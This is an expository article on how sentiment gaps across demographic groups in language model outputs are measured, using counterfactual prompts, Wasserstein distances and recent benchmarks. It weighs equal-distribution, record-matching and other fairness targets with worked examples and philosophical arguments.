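# Which Sentiment Distributions Should Language Models Aim for Across Demographic Groups?

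## What a sentiment gap is and how it is measured

When a prompt names a nationality, religion, race or occupation, the tone of the text a language model writes next often depends on which one it names. To study this, researchers give each text a sentiment score, here from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They then compare the spread of scores for one group, called its sentiment distribution, with the spread for another. A sentiment gap is a difference between two such distributions. The term does not imply that the difference is unfair, and people who work on these systems disagree about which gaps, if any, a model should have.

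*Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports an early measurement. The researchers had the largest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, continue the words "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times, then repeated this with "an accountant" in place of "a baker". The texts about bakers tended to be more positive, and the distance between the two sentiment distributions was 0.13, where the maximum is 1. In 2025 and 2026 researchers still swap the group's name and compare the outputs, but they test chat models and often have a second language model judge pairs of answers for tone and substance.

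### From one prompt to a distribution of scores

A language model can continue the same prompt in many ways. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and stopped each text at 50 tokens. One gloomy sentence about an accountant may therefore be due to chance, but a thousand sentences give a usable picture of what the model tends to write.

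A sentiment classifier, usually a trained model, then scores each text. Huang and colleagues used a commercial service from Google, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, and a simple counter of opinion words. For a text with *p* positive and *n* negative words, the counter's score is *p*/(*p* + *n*), or 0.5 if the text has none. BERT labelled 92.7% of a standard validation set correctly and the word counter only 69.6%, but the counter could not have learned to associate a country or a job with positive or negative sentiment, as trained classifiers sometimes do. On 100 sentences, the rank correlations with human ratings were 0.75 for Google's service, 0.79 for BERT and 0.67 for the word counter. Because the three classifiers spread their scores differently, distances measured with different classifiers are not comparable.

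Counterfactual prompts differ only in the word that names the group. Huang and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings for each of three attributes (country, occupation and personal name) and filled each opening with every name on a list. For example, "People from Denmark are" became "People from Iraq are". Any difference between the resulting distributions of scores, beyond random variation in sampling, comes from the model's response to that one word.

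The average sentiment gap depends on which names are compared. For countries, Huang and colleagues ran a long list through a model and kept ten names that tended to produce the most positive or the most negative text: Syria, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, Iraq, Denmark, Iceland, Finland, Chile and Italy. An average gap over these ten describes the extremes, and the gap between two countries picked at random would probably be smaller.

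Some tests do not swap names. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes counterfactual datasets from prompt-based ones, in which a model completes sentence openings or answers questions and researchers look for bias in its output. BOLD, a widely used prompt-based dataset, takes its openings from Wikipedia articles about, for example, actors and actresses. These openings are closer to real writing, but they differ in more than the group, so a gap on BOLD combines the effect of the group's name with that of the rest of the sentence.

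### Parity at one threshold, and at all of them

Two distributions can differ in many ways, and a test needs one number. The number that Huang and colleagues chose comes from research on automated decisions such as lending and hiring. There a model gives each applicant a score, and a cut-off, or threshold, turns the score into a yes or a no. Demographic parity is the condition that the share of yeses be the same in every group. Carried over to text, with a threshold written τ (tau), it requires that the share of texts scoring above τ be the same for groups A and B. The shortfall from parity is

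$$|P(S_A > \tau) - P(S_B > \tau)|$$

where *S* is the sentiment score of a randomly drawn text and *P* is a probability.

Parity at one threshold is a weak condition. Suppose 60% of the texts about each of two groups score above 0.5, but those texts all score 0.9 for one group and 0.6 for the other. The groups have equal shares of texts above 0.5, but above 0.7 the shares are 60% and zero. In *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed a stricter condition, which they named strong demographic parity, under which the whole distribution of scores must be the same for every group. The groups then have equal shares above any threshold. This matters for generated text too, because whoever trains a language model rarely knows what threshold, if any, a later user will apply.

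Real distributions are never exactly the same, so the strong condition needs a measure of how much they differ. Jiang and colleagues used the Wasserstein-1 distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand spread along the line from 0 to 1, this is the least average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other.

This has an exact link to thresholds. Take a single text and move its score from 0.4 to 0.6. Its label changes from positive to negative, or back, only if the threshold lies between those two values, and for a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 the chance of that is 0.2, the distance moved. Averaged over all texts, then, the distance travelled equals the expected share of labels that change. On a line the cheapest plan keeps the scores in order, lowest to lowest and highest to highest. If one draws for each group the curve showing what share of texts lies at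 or below each score, the cost of that plan is the area between the two curves, measured in horizontal strips. Measured in vertical strips, the same area is the gap between the groups' shares, added up over every threshold:

$$W_1(A,B) = \int_0^1 |P(S_A > \tau) - P(S_B > \tau)|\, d\tau$$

So the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average shortfall from parity over all thresholds. For bakers and accountants, the distance of 0.13 means that the shares of "positive" texts differ by an average of 13 percentage points across thresholds. Jiang and colleagues also showed that the distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

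*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, lists total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence alongside the Wasserstein distance. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share of texts at each score, so it does not depend on how far apart the scores are. If all texts about one group score 0.5 and all texts about another score 0.6, total variation is 1, its maximum, the same as if the scores were 0 and 1. The Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, which is much closer to what a reader would notice.

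### A worked example

Suppose 20% of a model's texts about group A score 0.2, 50% score 0.5 and 30% score 0.8. For group B, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. All texts about both groups score above any threshold below 0.2, and none score above a threshold of 0.8 or higher, so only thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 contribute to the gap.

| Threshold | A above | B above | Gap | Width of range | Gap × width |
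|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The distance is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. Moving sand gives the same answer. Turning A into B means shifting 10% of the texts from 0.8 down to 0.5 and 20% from 0.5 down to 0.2. In total, 30% of the texts move by 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The averages, 0.53 for A and 0.44 for B, also differ by 0.09, because A has a larger share of texts above every threshold where the groups differ.

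Two groups can have the same average sentiment even when their scores are distributed differently. Suppose half the texts about one group score 0.2 and half score 0.8, while every text about another group scores 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but every score in the first group must move by 0.3 to match the second, so the distance between the distributions is 0.30, more than three times the distance between A and B. If a model wrote either glowing or hostile text about one nationality and bland text about another, this distance would show the gap that a comparison of averages would miss.

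The distance doesn't show whether A or B comes off better, and in a case like the last one neither does. Some researchers therefore report signed differences. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, a 2026 paper, sorts texts into positive, neutral and negative. For each class, it subtracts the share for women from the share for men, and the share for Black people from the share for white people. These differences show the direction of the gap, but they treat a mildly positive text the same as a strongly positive one.

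### Many prompts, many groups

One pair of prompts is an anecdote. For a test over many prompts and groups, Huang and colleagues defined two averages. The individual fairness score compares groups within the same sentence opening. With *M* openings and *K* groups it is

$$\text{I.F.} = \frac{2}{M K (K-1)} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{a<b} W_1(P_{m,a},\, P_{m,b})$$

where $P_{m,a}$ is the distribution of scores when opening *m* names group *a*, and the inner sum runs over every pair of groups. For the 29 occupations and ten openings in the study this means 406 pairs per opening and 4,060 distances. Lower is more equal. Huang and colleagues call a model counterfactually fair for sentiment when the distance between a prompt and each of its counterfactuals stays below a small number ε, which the user has to choose.

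The group fairness score puts all the texts about a group into one pool, whatever the opening, and compares that pool with the pool of all texts about all groups:

$$\text{G.F.} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{a} W_1(P_a,\, P_*)$$

Here $P_a$ is the pooled distribution for group *a* and $P_*$ is the distribution for the whole test. For personal names, Huang and colleagues pooled 17 male names into one group and 17 female names into another.

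The individual and group scores can disagree. Suppose that after one opening all texts about A score 0.8 and all texts about B score 0.2, and that after another opening the positions reverse. Each group's pool is then half 0.2 and half 0.8. The individual score is 0.6, but the group score is zero because the two gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out when pooled. The scores also differ in scale, because the group score measures each group's distance from the common pool rather than from the other group. With two groups of equal size, that distance is half as large, so groups A and B in the worked example, which are 0.09 apart, would get a group score of 0.045.

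### Measurement in 2025 and 2026

Later studies also swap the demographic term in a prompt, but their prompts, classifiers and statistics differ from those of 2019. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) ran 22 models on prompts that differed only in the pronoun, from "he" and "she" to newer forms such as "xe". They scored the sentiment of each continuation from 0 to 1 and averaged how far each pronoun's score was from the mean across pronouns. Sentiment varied little between pronouns in any of the models, and part of that variation is chance, because the formula uses only one score per prompt and pronoun. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, also from 2025, found few notable differences between groups. Texts by GPT-4o mini about women scored 0.14 and those about men 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, a difference equal to 0.015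 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the methods differ, these results can be compared only roughly with the 0.13 for bakers and accountants, but average gaps of this size would be hard for a reader to see in any single text.

Groups with a small gap in sentiment can differ more on other measures. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) ran the BOLD openings through eleven Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. The continuations about African Americans were slightly more positive in sentiment than those about European Americans, but they were also more often toxic. A sentiment score measures the tone of a text, which is a poor guide to its attitude towards the people in it. An obituary for the victims of a bombing, for example, is grim but may be entirely respectful.

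This is one reason some researchers have turned to model judges. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Three language models graded the answers on four points, at most one of which partly concerns sentiment: whether the substance would stay the same if the group changed, whether the answer assumed the person was equally capable, whether the tone was even, and whether the answer volunteered remarks about the group.

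The size of a gap means little until one knows how large it would be with no group effect. A judge that compares two long answers will nearly always find some difference, and so will a distance measure applied to two finite samples, even if both come from the same distribution. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, took the most care over this. They swapped the countries in invented conflicts to make 5,600 pairs of prompts, and had a model judge rate the unevenness of each pair of answers from 0 to 15. As controls they used fictional countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. In all seven models they tested, pairs of countries in real conflict or tension scored between 0.50 and 2.11 points higher than the controls. Rewording the opening sentence without changing the countries also produced a good deal of unevenness, and swapping the countries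 added 1.24 points. The 2019 study has no such baseline for its 0.13, though with 1,000 texts on each side chance is unlikely to account for much of it.

All these figures concern text *about* a group, not how well a model serves users who *belong* to it. A model might write warmly about Moroccans and still give a Moroccan user a vaguer answer to a medical question, or write negatively about accountants and still do an accountant's calculations correctly. Abboud and colleagues tested separately whether an analysis shifts towards a user's stated nationality. Shan and colleagues likewise treated sentiment separately from a model's accuracy on math word problems when the pronoun changes. Either kind of gap may matter, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other, and the dispute about sentiment distributions concerns text about groups.

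### What a distance of zero leaves open

Two groups have equal sentiment when the distance between their sentiment distributions is zero, but this definition does not show that equal sentiment is right. In lending, where the measure began, a score above the threshold gets someone a loan, and the case for approving equal shares of each group rests on what people gain or lose. No baker gains anything when a sentence about a baker scores 0.7, so equal sentiment needs a different justification. Huang and colleagues trained models with smaller gaps but left the goal open, remarking that law or regulators might define it.

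The distance can also be measured between a model's outputs and an outside reference, instead of between groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Wasserstein-1 distance to compare a model's answers with people's survey answers. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) measures how far the sentiment of a model's texts about each ethnic group shifts from that of Wikipedia's texts. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) traces such choices to two meanings of "biased". In the first, a model is biased if it departs from the world as it is, so each group has its own correct value. In the second, it is biased if it departs from an ideal of equal treatment, so the correct value is the same for every group. A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Anything that outputs are measured against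 is a comparator, and it becomes a target only when someone adopts it as the standard and gives reasons for doing so.

There are four positions on which sentiment distribution a model should aim for. Under the equal-distribution target, every group has the same sentiment distribution, so the distance between any two groups is zero. Under the record-matching target, sentiment about each group matches a reference, such as the training text, an encyclopedia, documented facts or opinion surveys, even if the groups then differ widely. Under the context-conditional target, sentiment is equal across groups when the relevant features of the context are the same. A text about a country at war may be more negative than one about a country at peace, but not more negative than one about another country in a similar war. The fourth position is that no distribution is the right aim, and that developers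 should instead protect people from particular harms, such as text that demeans, stereotypes or erases them.

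## The case for equal sentiment across groups

The argument for equal sentiment distributions starts from counterfactual prompts, which differ only in the word for the group. Supporters of parity hold that this word alone is no reason to portray anyone worse. Zhang and colleagues say that such tests suit situations in which demographic features should ideally have no influence. One of their examples is a pair of sentences in which a Black woman and a White man each say they love a song. If a classifier scores the two sentences differently, the difference comes from how the speaker is described.

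Supporters also argue that small differences in sentiment add up at scale. One gloomy sentence about an accountant is harmless, and a rule for single texts would allow it. But GPT-2's sentiment distributions for bakers and accountants were 0.13 apart. At that distance, if the model wrote a million texts about each, the number counted as positive would differ by 130,000 on average across thresholds. People who read many of these texts would repeatedly see accountants described slightly less favorably. Whether this would change their opinion of accountants is an empirical question, which a sentiment distance can't settle. Any fault would lie in the texts taken together, which is why the target applies to the distribution.

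A third argument is about the burden of proof. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered officials who must divide publicly owned goods in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). If they hand out unequal shares, others may rightly suspect favouritism, so one may think of equality as the default, and officials need a moral reason to depart from it. By the same reasoning, equal warmth is the default for a language model, and a developer whose model writes less warmly about one nationality owes an explanation.

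How far the case for equal sentiment extends depends on why equality is the default. Parfit noted that if the point is only to avoid partiality, there is no case for correcting an unequal result when an honest attempt at equal shares has innocently failed. Nobody has been partial, either, if wind scatters the goods unequally. Sentiment gaps often resemble these cases more than favouritism, because they can arise without anyone choosing them. Supporters of parity therefore need a stronger premise, such as that equal portrayal is right in itself, or that a company takes on the distributor's role when it knows about a gap, could shrink it and releases the model anyway.

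Parity is also practical to audit, because an auditor can test for it with a list of groups, some sentence openings and a classifier. To check whether text about Iraq is as positive as it should be, someone must first choose the right level of positivity, which means judging the country's history. A company that offers the same model in two countries hostile to each other has good reason to avoid such judgements.

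### Treating similar cases alike

In machine learning the moral argument usually takes one of two forms. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave one of them in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), whose principle is that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be a number from 0 to 1 for how different two people are in the respects that matter to the task, and let *M*(*x*) be the distribution of outcomes that the system gives to *x*. The condition is

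$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

where *D* is a statistical distance between the two distributions. If *D* is total variation and two prompts are only 0.02 apart, the shares of positive texts can differ by at most 2 percentage points, whatever the threshold. Huang and colleagues apply the idea to text by counting prompts as similar when they share all their words except the sensitive ones.

The argument depends mostly on that step. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the principle to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency, and notes that somebody has to define similarity for each context, which is not simple. *Fairness Through Awareness* shows that the principle leads to parity between two groups only if the groups are close. It measures closeness by the earthmover (or Wasserstein) distance, applied to the members of the groups rather than to how the system treats them. So "treat like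 cases alike" supports equal sentiment where the groups are alike in the relevant respects, and permits a gap where they are not.

Dwork and colleagues showed with several examples that parity doesn't guarantee fair treatment of individuals. A model could write warmly about one country's warlords and coldly about its nurses and still match another country's sentiment distribution exactly.

The other form comes from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), which calls a decision fair towards a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Its method uses a causal model of how the data about people arose, so changing a person's race may also change other facts about them. Huang and colleagues use a much simpler causal graph that represents only the language model, so only the group word changes.

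Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that every algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. The title of a 2024 reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, states the opposite view.

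### Names, states, occupations and creeds

The case for equal sentiment is strongest for personal names. A reader of "Jake went to the store" can guess at Jake's sex, age and background from his name, but not at how the trip went. If a model writes a gloomier continuation when only the name changes, the difference is hard to justify. Words for race and sex are similar, at least in sentences about everyday life.

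People's names also make for easy counterfactuals. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) notes that counterfactual fairness has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to ours. For a person's name the choice hardly matters, because a world in which Jake's parents picked another name is otherwise much like this one. Replacing Syria with Denmark is harder. Changing only the word turns a true sentence about the Syrian civil war into a false one about Denmark, and if the history changes too, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the word.

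The difficulty is that these words refer to different kinds of things. A state has a government and a record, which people can praise or condemn. An occupation is an activity, so even an admiring text about firefighters may have low sentiment because it will probably mention fires. A religion or ideology consists partly of claims and practices that people, including believers, dispute. Equal sentiment towards a creed that calls for violence and one that forbids it would be a strange ideal.

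Still, the people these words describe have most of the claim to equal sentiment that Jake has. A Syrian shopkeeper did not start the war, and criticism of a doctrine need not extend to everyone raised in it. The strength of the case for equal sentiment therefore depends largely on the sentence. It is nearly as strong for "My friend is a baker, and we" as it is for names, since a friend's job has little bearing on how an evening together turns out, but it is much weaker for "The government of Syria".

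In *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a way to separate fair from unfair effects of group membership. In their example, women apply more often than men to college departments that admit few applicants. It is unfair if the college treats a woman worse than an equally qualified man who applied to the same department. If it rejects more women only because of the departments they chose, one could consider this fair as far as the college's responsibility goes. A supporter of parity could likewise object when a text is more negative merely because its subject is Syrian, but accept negativity that comes from a war the text is about. Accepting this brings the supporter close to the context-conditional target.

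### A benchmark built on parity

The Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index, which Shan and colleagues published in 2025, is limited to prompts for which the case for parity is strong. They took prompts beginning with "he" or "she" from a public collection and removed those that mentioned places, nationalities, religions, personal names or occupations, such as "He is a doctor at the local hospital". They then sampled 200 of the remaining 1,459 prompts and wrote each with eleven sets of pronouns.

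The index includes a sentiment neutrality score, defined as 1 minus the average deviation from the mean across pronouns. A score of 1 means changing the pronoun never changed the sentiment. The 22 models scored between 0.672 (Yi-1.5) and 0.830 (Claude 4 Sonnet), and Shan and colleagues describe them all as strongly neutral. But the lowest and highest scores correspond to average deviations of 0.33 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. These deviations are not small, although chance accounts for part of them.

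The results also show that an audit can avoid rulings on history and still involve judgement, in this case about which classifier to use. When Shan and colleagues rescored the texts with VADER, a classifier based on a word list and a few rules, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.785, but some models scored much lower. Qwen 3 fell from 0.758 to 0.466. GPT-2 scored higher than DeepSeek V3 with the original classifier (0.719 to 0.684) but lower with VADER (0.452 to 0.650).

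The full index averages seven measures, and several of the others also reward equality. For occupations, a model writes about electricians, dental hygienists and 78 other kinds of worker, given no hint of their gender. It scores higher the closer it comes to using every set of pronouns equally often, including sets that few people use. None of the models produced a newer pronoun such as "xe" in this test.

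### Equal to what?

The sentiment neutrality score is the same whether every pronoun gets 0.9 or every pronoun gets 0.1. The index measures toxicity in the same way, so a model that insulted everyone equally would get a perfect "Non-Toxicity Score". Parfit made the general point that comparative justice concerns how people fare relative to one another, so there is no comparative injustice if everyone suffers equal injustice. Objecting to uniformly hostile text therefore requires a standard that does not depend on comparison.

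Parity therefore leaves open which distribution all the groups should share. One option is neutral text, with every score near 0.5. This favours nobody and does not depend on which groups are in the test, but a model that wrote about weddings and funerals in the same flat tone would be of little use. Another option is the distribution of the most favoured group. No group would get worse text than before, but any flattery in the favoured group's texts would become the standard for all. There may also be no most favoured group, as in the earlier case where one nationality's texts were either glowing or hostile and another's were bland.

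A third possibility is the pooled average, the mixture of texts about all groups, which Huang and colleagues use as the baseline in their group fairness score. It is easy to compute, but it preserves extremes. If all texts about one group score 0.2 and all texts about another score 0.8, half the pooled texts score 0.2 and half score 0.8, and a model that matched this distribution for each group would write hostile text about both groups half the time.

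Jiang and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein barycenter, the distribution that all groups can reach with the least total movement. If group *a* has distribution $P_a$ and weight $p_a$, such as its share of the population, the barycenter is

$$P^{*} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_a p_a\, W(P_a, P)$$

where *W* is the cost of moving one distribution onto another. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) likens it to a weighted midpoint. For groups of equal size at 0.2 and 0.8, the version with squared distances puts every text at 0.5.

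To build this version, sort each group's texts from lowest score to highest. The quantile function $Q_a(u)$ gives the score at rank *u*, so $Q_a(0.5)$ is the median. As *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) sets out, the squared cost between two groups is the squared difference between their scores at the same rank, averaged over all ranks. At any one rank, the value with the smallest weighted sum of squared differences from the groups' scores is their weighted mean. Hence

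$$Q^{*}(u) = \sum_a p_a\, Q_a(u)$$

For groups A and B from the earlier worked example, with equal weights, this gives:

| Texts, ranked by score | A | B | Barycenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Next 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Next 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Next 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Highest 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The barycenter's mean is 0.485, halfway between the groups' means of 0.53 and 0.44. The pool of A and B has the same mean, but the squared distance the groups must move to reach it is twice as large. Chiappa and colleagues describe how to move each group only part of the way to the barycenter, which requires smaller changes but leaves some gap between the groups.

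Squared distances suit systems that output a number. For yes-or-no decisions, Jiang and colleagues use the plain Wasserstein-1 distance because it minimizes the expected number of changed decisions. The best value at each rank is then the weighted median. With two groups of unequal size, that median is always the larger group's score, so the barycenter is the larger group's distribution and only the smaller group's scores move. This may achieve parity with the fewest changed decisions, but few people would call it a neutral compromise.

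The pooled average has a related weakness, because it depends on which groups somebody put on the list. Suppose that all texts about one group score 0.3 and all texts about two others score 0.6, with equal weights. The pooled mean is 0.5. Drop one of the groups at 0.6 and it falls to 0.45, although the model and its texts have not changed. The barycenters don't escape this:

| Common distribution | Mean with groups at 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | Mean with groups at 0.3, 0.6 |
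|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Most favoured group | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pooled average | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Barycenter, squared distances | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Barycenter, plain distances | 0.6 | anything from 0.3 to 0.6 |

There is no natural list of nationalities, religions or occupations, and Huang and colleagues chose the ten countries they tested because those countries produced extreme results.

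A deeper doubt about the barycenter is that moving scores as little as possible may matter less in text generation than in prediction. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) proves that, among all predictors that satisfy demographic parity, the one that moves every group to the barycenter stays closest to the best unconstrained predictor. But a continuation of "My friend is a baker, and we" has no correct sentiment to predict, so staying close to the old output is valuable only if that output was good, and the complaint about the gap is that some of it was not. The barycenter also specifies only the scores. Somebody still has to get the model to write different text, which can lose some of the original meaning.

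### Levelling down

A developer could close the sentiment gap between bakers and accountants by making the texts about bakers more negative, which would improve parity without making accountants better off.

Parfit called the general form of this worry the Levelling Down Objection. He aimed it at people who believe that inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, removing inequality must make things better in at least one way, however it happens. Suppose that half of a population is blind and the other half then loses its sight. Nobody gains, but the inequality is gone, so on this view the outcome is better in one way. Many people find that absurd. The objection still applies if equality is only one value among several and blinding people would be worse overall, because, as Parfit (2012) insisted, a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

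Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts the implication that Parfit thought absurd. He traces the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. Temkin thinks this is false. As far as justice is concerned, he holds, a world in which decent people and vicious thugs both live well is worse than one in which the decent people live well and the thugs live badly, though it is worse for no one. If the Slogan is false, unfairness can count against an outcome even if removing it benefits nobody. Temkin does not want to blind anyone, since he thinks that "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

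Even if Temkin is right, his reply supports sentiment parity less than it may seem to, because he is defending equality in how well people's lives go, not in how texts about them score. Supporters of parity mostly care about its effects, such as the attitudes readers form, so those effects have to justify it. They could add that stigma is comparative. If a model is equally rude about every nationality, no nationality looks worse than the rest. That would be one benefit of levelling down, but a poor reason to prefer such a model to a polite one with a small gap between groups.

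Levelling down also happens in practice. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many methods for making automated decisions fairer reach equality partly by making the system worse for groups it served well, even where this does nothing for the others. They blame a habit of measuring only the gaps between groups, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Their objection is strongest in areas such as cancer screening, where a less accurate test harms patients. It is weaker for sentiment, because more positive text is not always better. If a model praises Danes excessively, toning down the praise is an improvement. But telling excessive praise from deserved praise requires judging the content of the text, which parity was supposed to make unnecessary.

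Parfit also described a form of egalitarianism that avoids the objection. On this view, people who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. For text, this supports matching every group to the most favoured group's distribution rather than to the pool or the barycenter, both of which lower some group's scores. Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum that every group must reach. A developer might require that at least 60% of the texts about any group score above 0.5. A model would pass if accountants were at 60% and bakers at 90%, but a supporter of parity could still object to accountants always ranking below bakers.

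## The case for matching the world or the written record

An equal distribution and a minimum for every group both ignore what has happened to the groups. Supporters of the record-matching target object that a model should describe the world as it is. Text about war is sadder than text about peace because war is worse, and a model that wrote as cheerfully about Syria during its civil war as about Denmark would mislead its readers. On this view, a sentiment gap is a fault only if it misrepresents what the model should describe.

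Expectations drawn from experience are also useful. Gupta, Venkit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models*, take this point from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who held that mental shortcuts help people judge quickly. For example, anyone who reads that a large mouse climbed over a small elephant immediately pictures the right relative sizes. They suggest that such common-sense expectations could also help a language model. Kahneman criticized only systematic errors caused by factors irrelevant to the task. Supporters of parity could accept that principle, so much of the dispute is about when a nationality or a religion is relevant.

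### Four kinds of record

People who want a model to match "the record" may have any of four references in mind. The training text has the closest link to how language models work. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that text *x* follows a given prompt in the training data, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the model gives it. Training on next-token prediction lowers the average of −log *q*(*x*), which equals

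$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when *q* and *p* are the same. A model that learned perfectly would therefore produce each text as often as it appears in the data (when sampled at a temperature of 1.0), and its sentiment distributions would match those of the data. If the purpose is to model language, such as predicting what someone will type next, the data's distribution is the right reference, and any adjustment for sentiment makes the predictions worse. But someone who asks a chat assistant about Iraq rarely wants to know what text would probably come next on the web.

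A curated source such as Wikipedia suits encyclopedic answers better, because its editors choose what to include and try to keep the tone neutral. Documented facts, such as casualty figures or crime rates, suit factual questions. Opinion surveys measure how people feel about a group, so they suit researchers who want a model to simulate public opinion. Such a simulation has to reproduce any differences in how people feel about different groups.

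These references can disagree about the same group. Suppose a country's civil war ended twenty years ago:

| Reference | What it records | Purpose it suits | Sentiment about this country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | What people wrote, and how often | Predicting or imitating text | Mostly negative, from old war reporting |
| Curated source | What editors chose to include | Encyclopedic answers | Mixed, since history sits beside geography and culture |
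| Documented facts | Events and conditions | Factual questions | None directly, though the country is now peaceful |
| Opinion surveys | How respondents feel | Simulating public opinion | Negative among old enemies, neutral elsewhere |

A model that wrote mostly negative text about this country would match only the first reference. Calling a gap "accurate" therefore means little without saying which reference it matches.

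### Models and opinion polls

One early test used surveys as the reference. Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024), in *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, asked five models of the time, including GPT-4, how one group feels about another. Some questions invited a yes or no ("Do Asian people like Black people?") and others were open, such as how French people view Thai people. They collected 18 answers for each pair of groups, scored them from −1 to 1 with the word-list classifier VADER and took the average. They then computed the correlation between these averages and real polls. For GPT-4, with both types of question mixed, the results were:

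| Groups | Poll | Pairs | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | About 1,000 people of each of six nationalities, 2022 | 42 | 0.62 | below 0.0001 |
| Religions | 10,588 Americans, 2022 | 36 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Races and ethnicities | 6,637 Americans, 2019 | 12 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the answers and the surveys were unrelated. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that model answers align well with the surveys, but for GPT-4 only the result for nationalities is clear. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on religions, with a correlation of 0.47.

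A high correlation also doesn't mean that the distributions match. If every one of GPT-4's scores rose by 0.3, the correlation would stay the same, so a model could be far too warm about everyone and still have a high correlation. Tanaka and colleagues chose this measure because the polls and the classifier use different scales. The questions were also about other people's feelings, and a model may correctly answer that many people in one country distrust another without writing negatively about either.

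The study is therefore evidence that models can simulate some public opinion, but not that they should adopt it. Adopting it would also require deciding whose opinion counts. The nationality poll recorded how Chinese, French, British, Korean, Thai and American respondents felt about Japan, which gives six possible targets for text about Japan.

### Reproducing a gap without widening it

A weaker version of the record-matching target allows a model to reproduce a gap but not to widen it. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the sentiment distributions for two groups in the reference, and $M_A$ and $M_B$ those in the model's output. The no-amplification standard is

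$$W_1(M_A, M_B) \le W_1(R_A, R_B)$$

Matching the written record is appealing because developers are responsible for any sentiment gap between groups that their model adds, even though they did not write the record. The defense that "the model only reflects society" may excuse a gap that was already there, but not the part the model added.

For a simple example, compare only the shares of negative texts:

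| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 12% | 4% | 8 points | |
| Model 1 | 10% | 5% | 5 points | Yes |
| Model 2 | 20% | 6% | 14 points | No |
| Model 3 | 30% | 22% | 8 points | Yes |

Model 3 passes even though it is far more negative about both groups than the reference, because the standard, like parity, limits only the difference between groups. The standard sets a maximum gap, so a model with no gap also passes, and a supporter of equal distributions could accept the standard as a first step.

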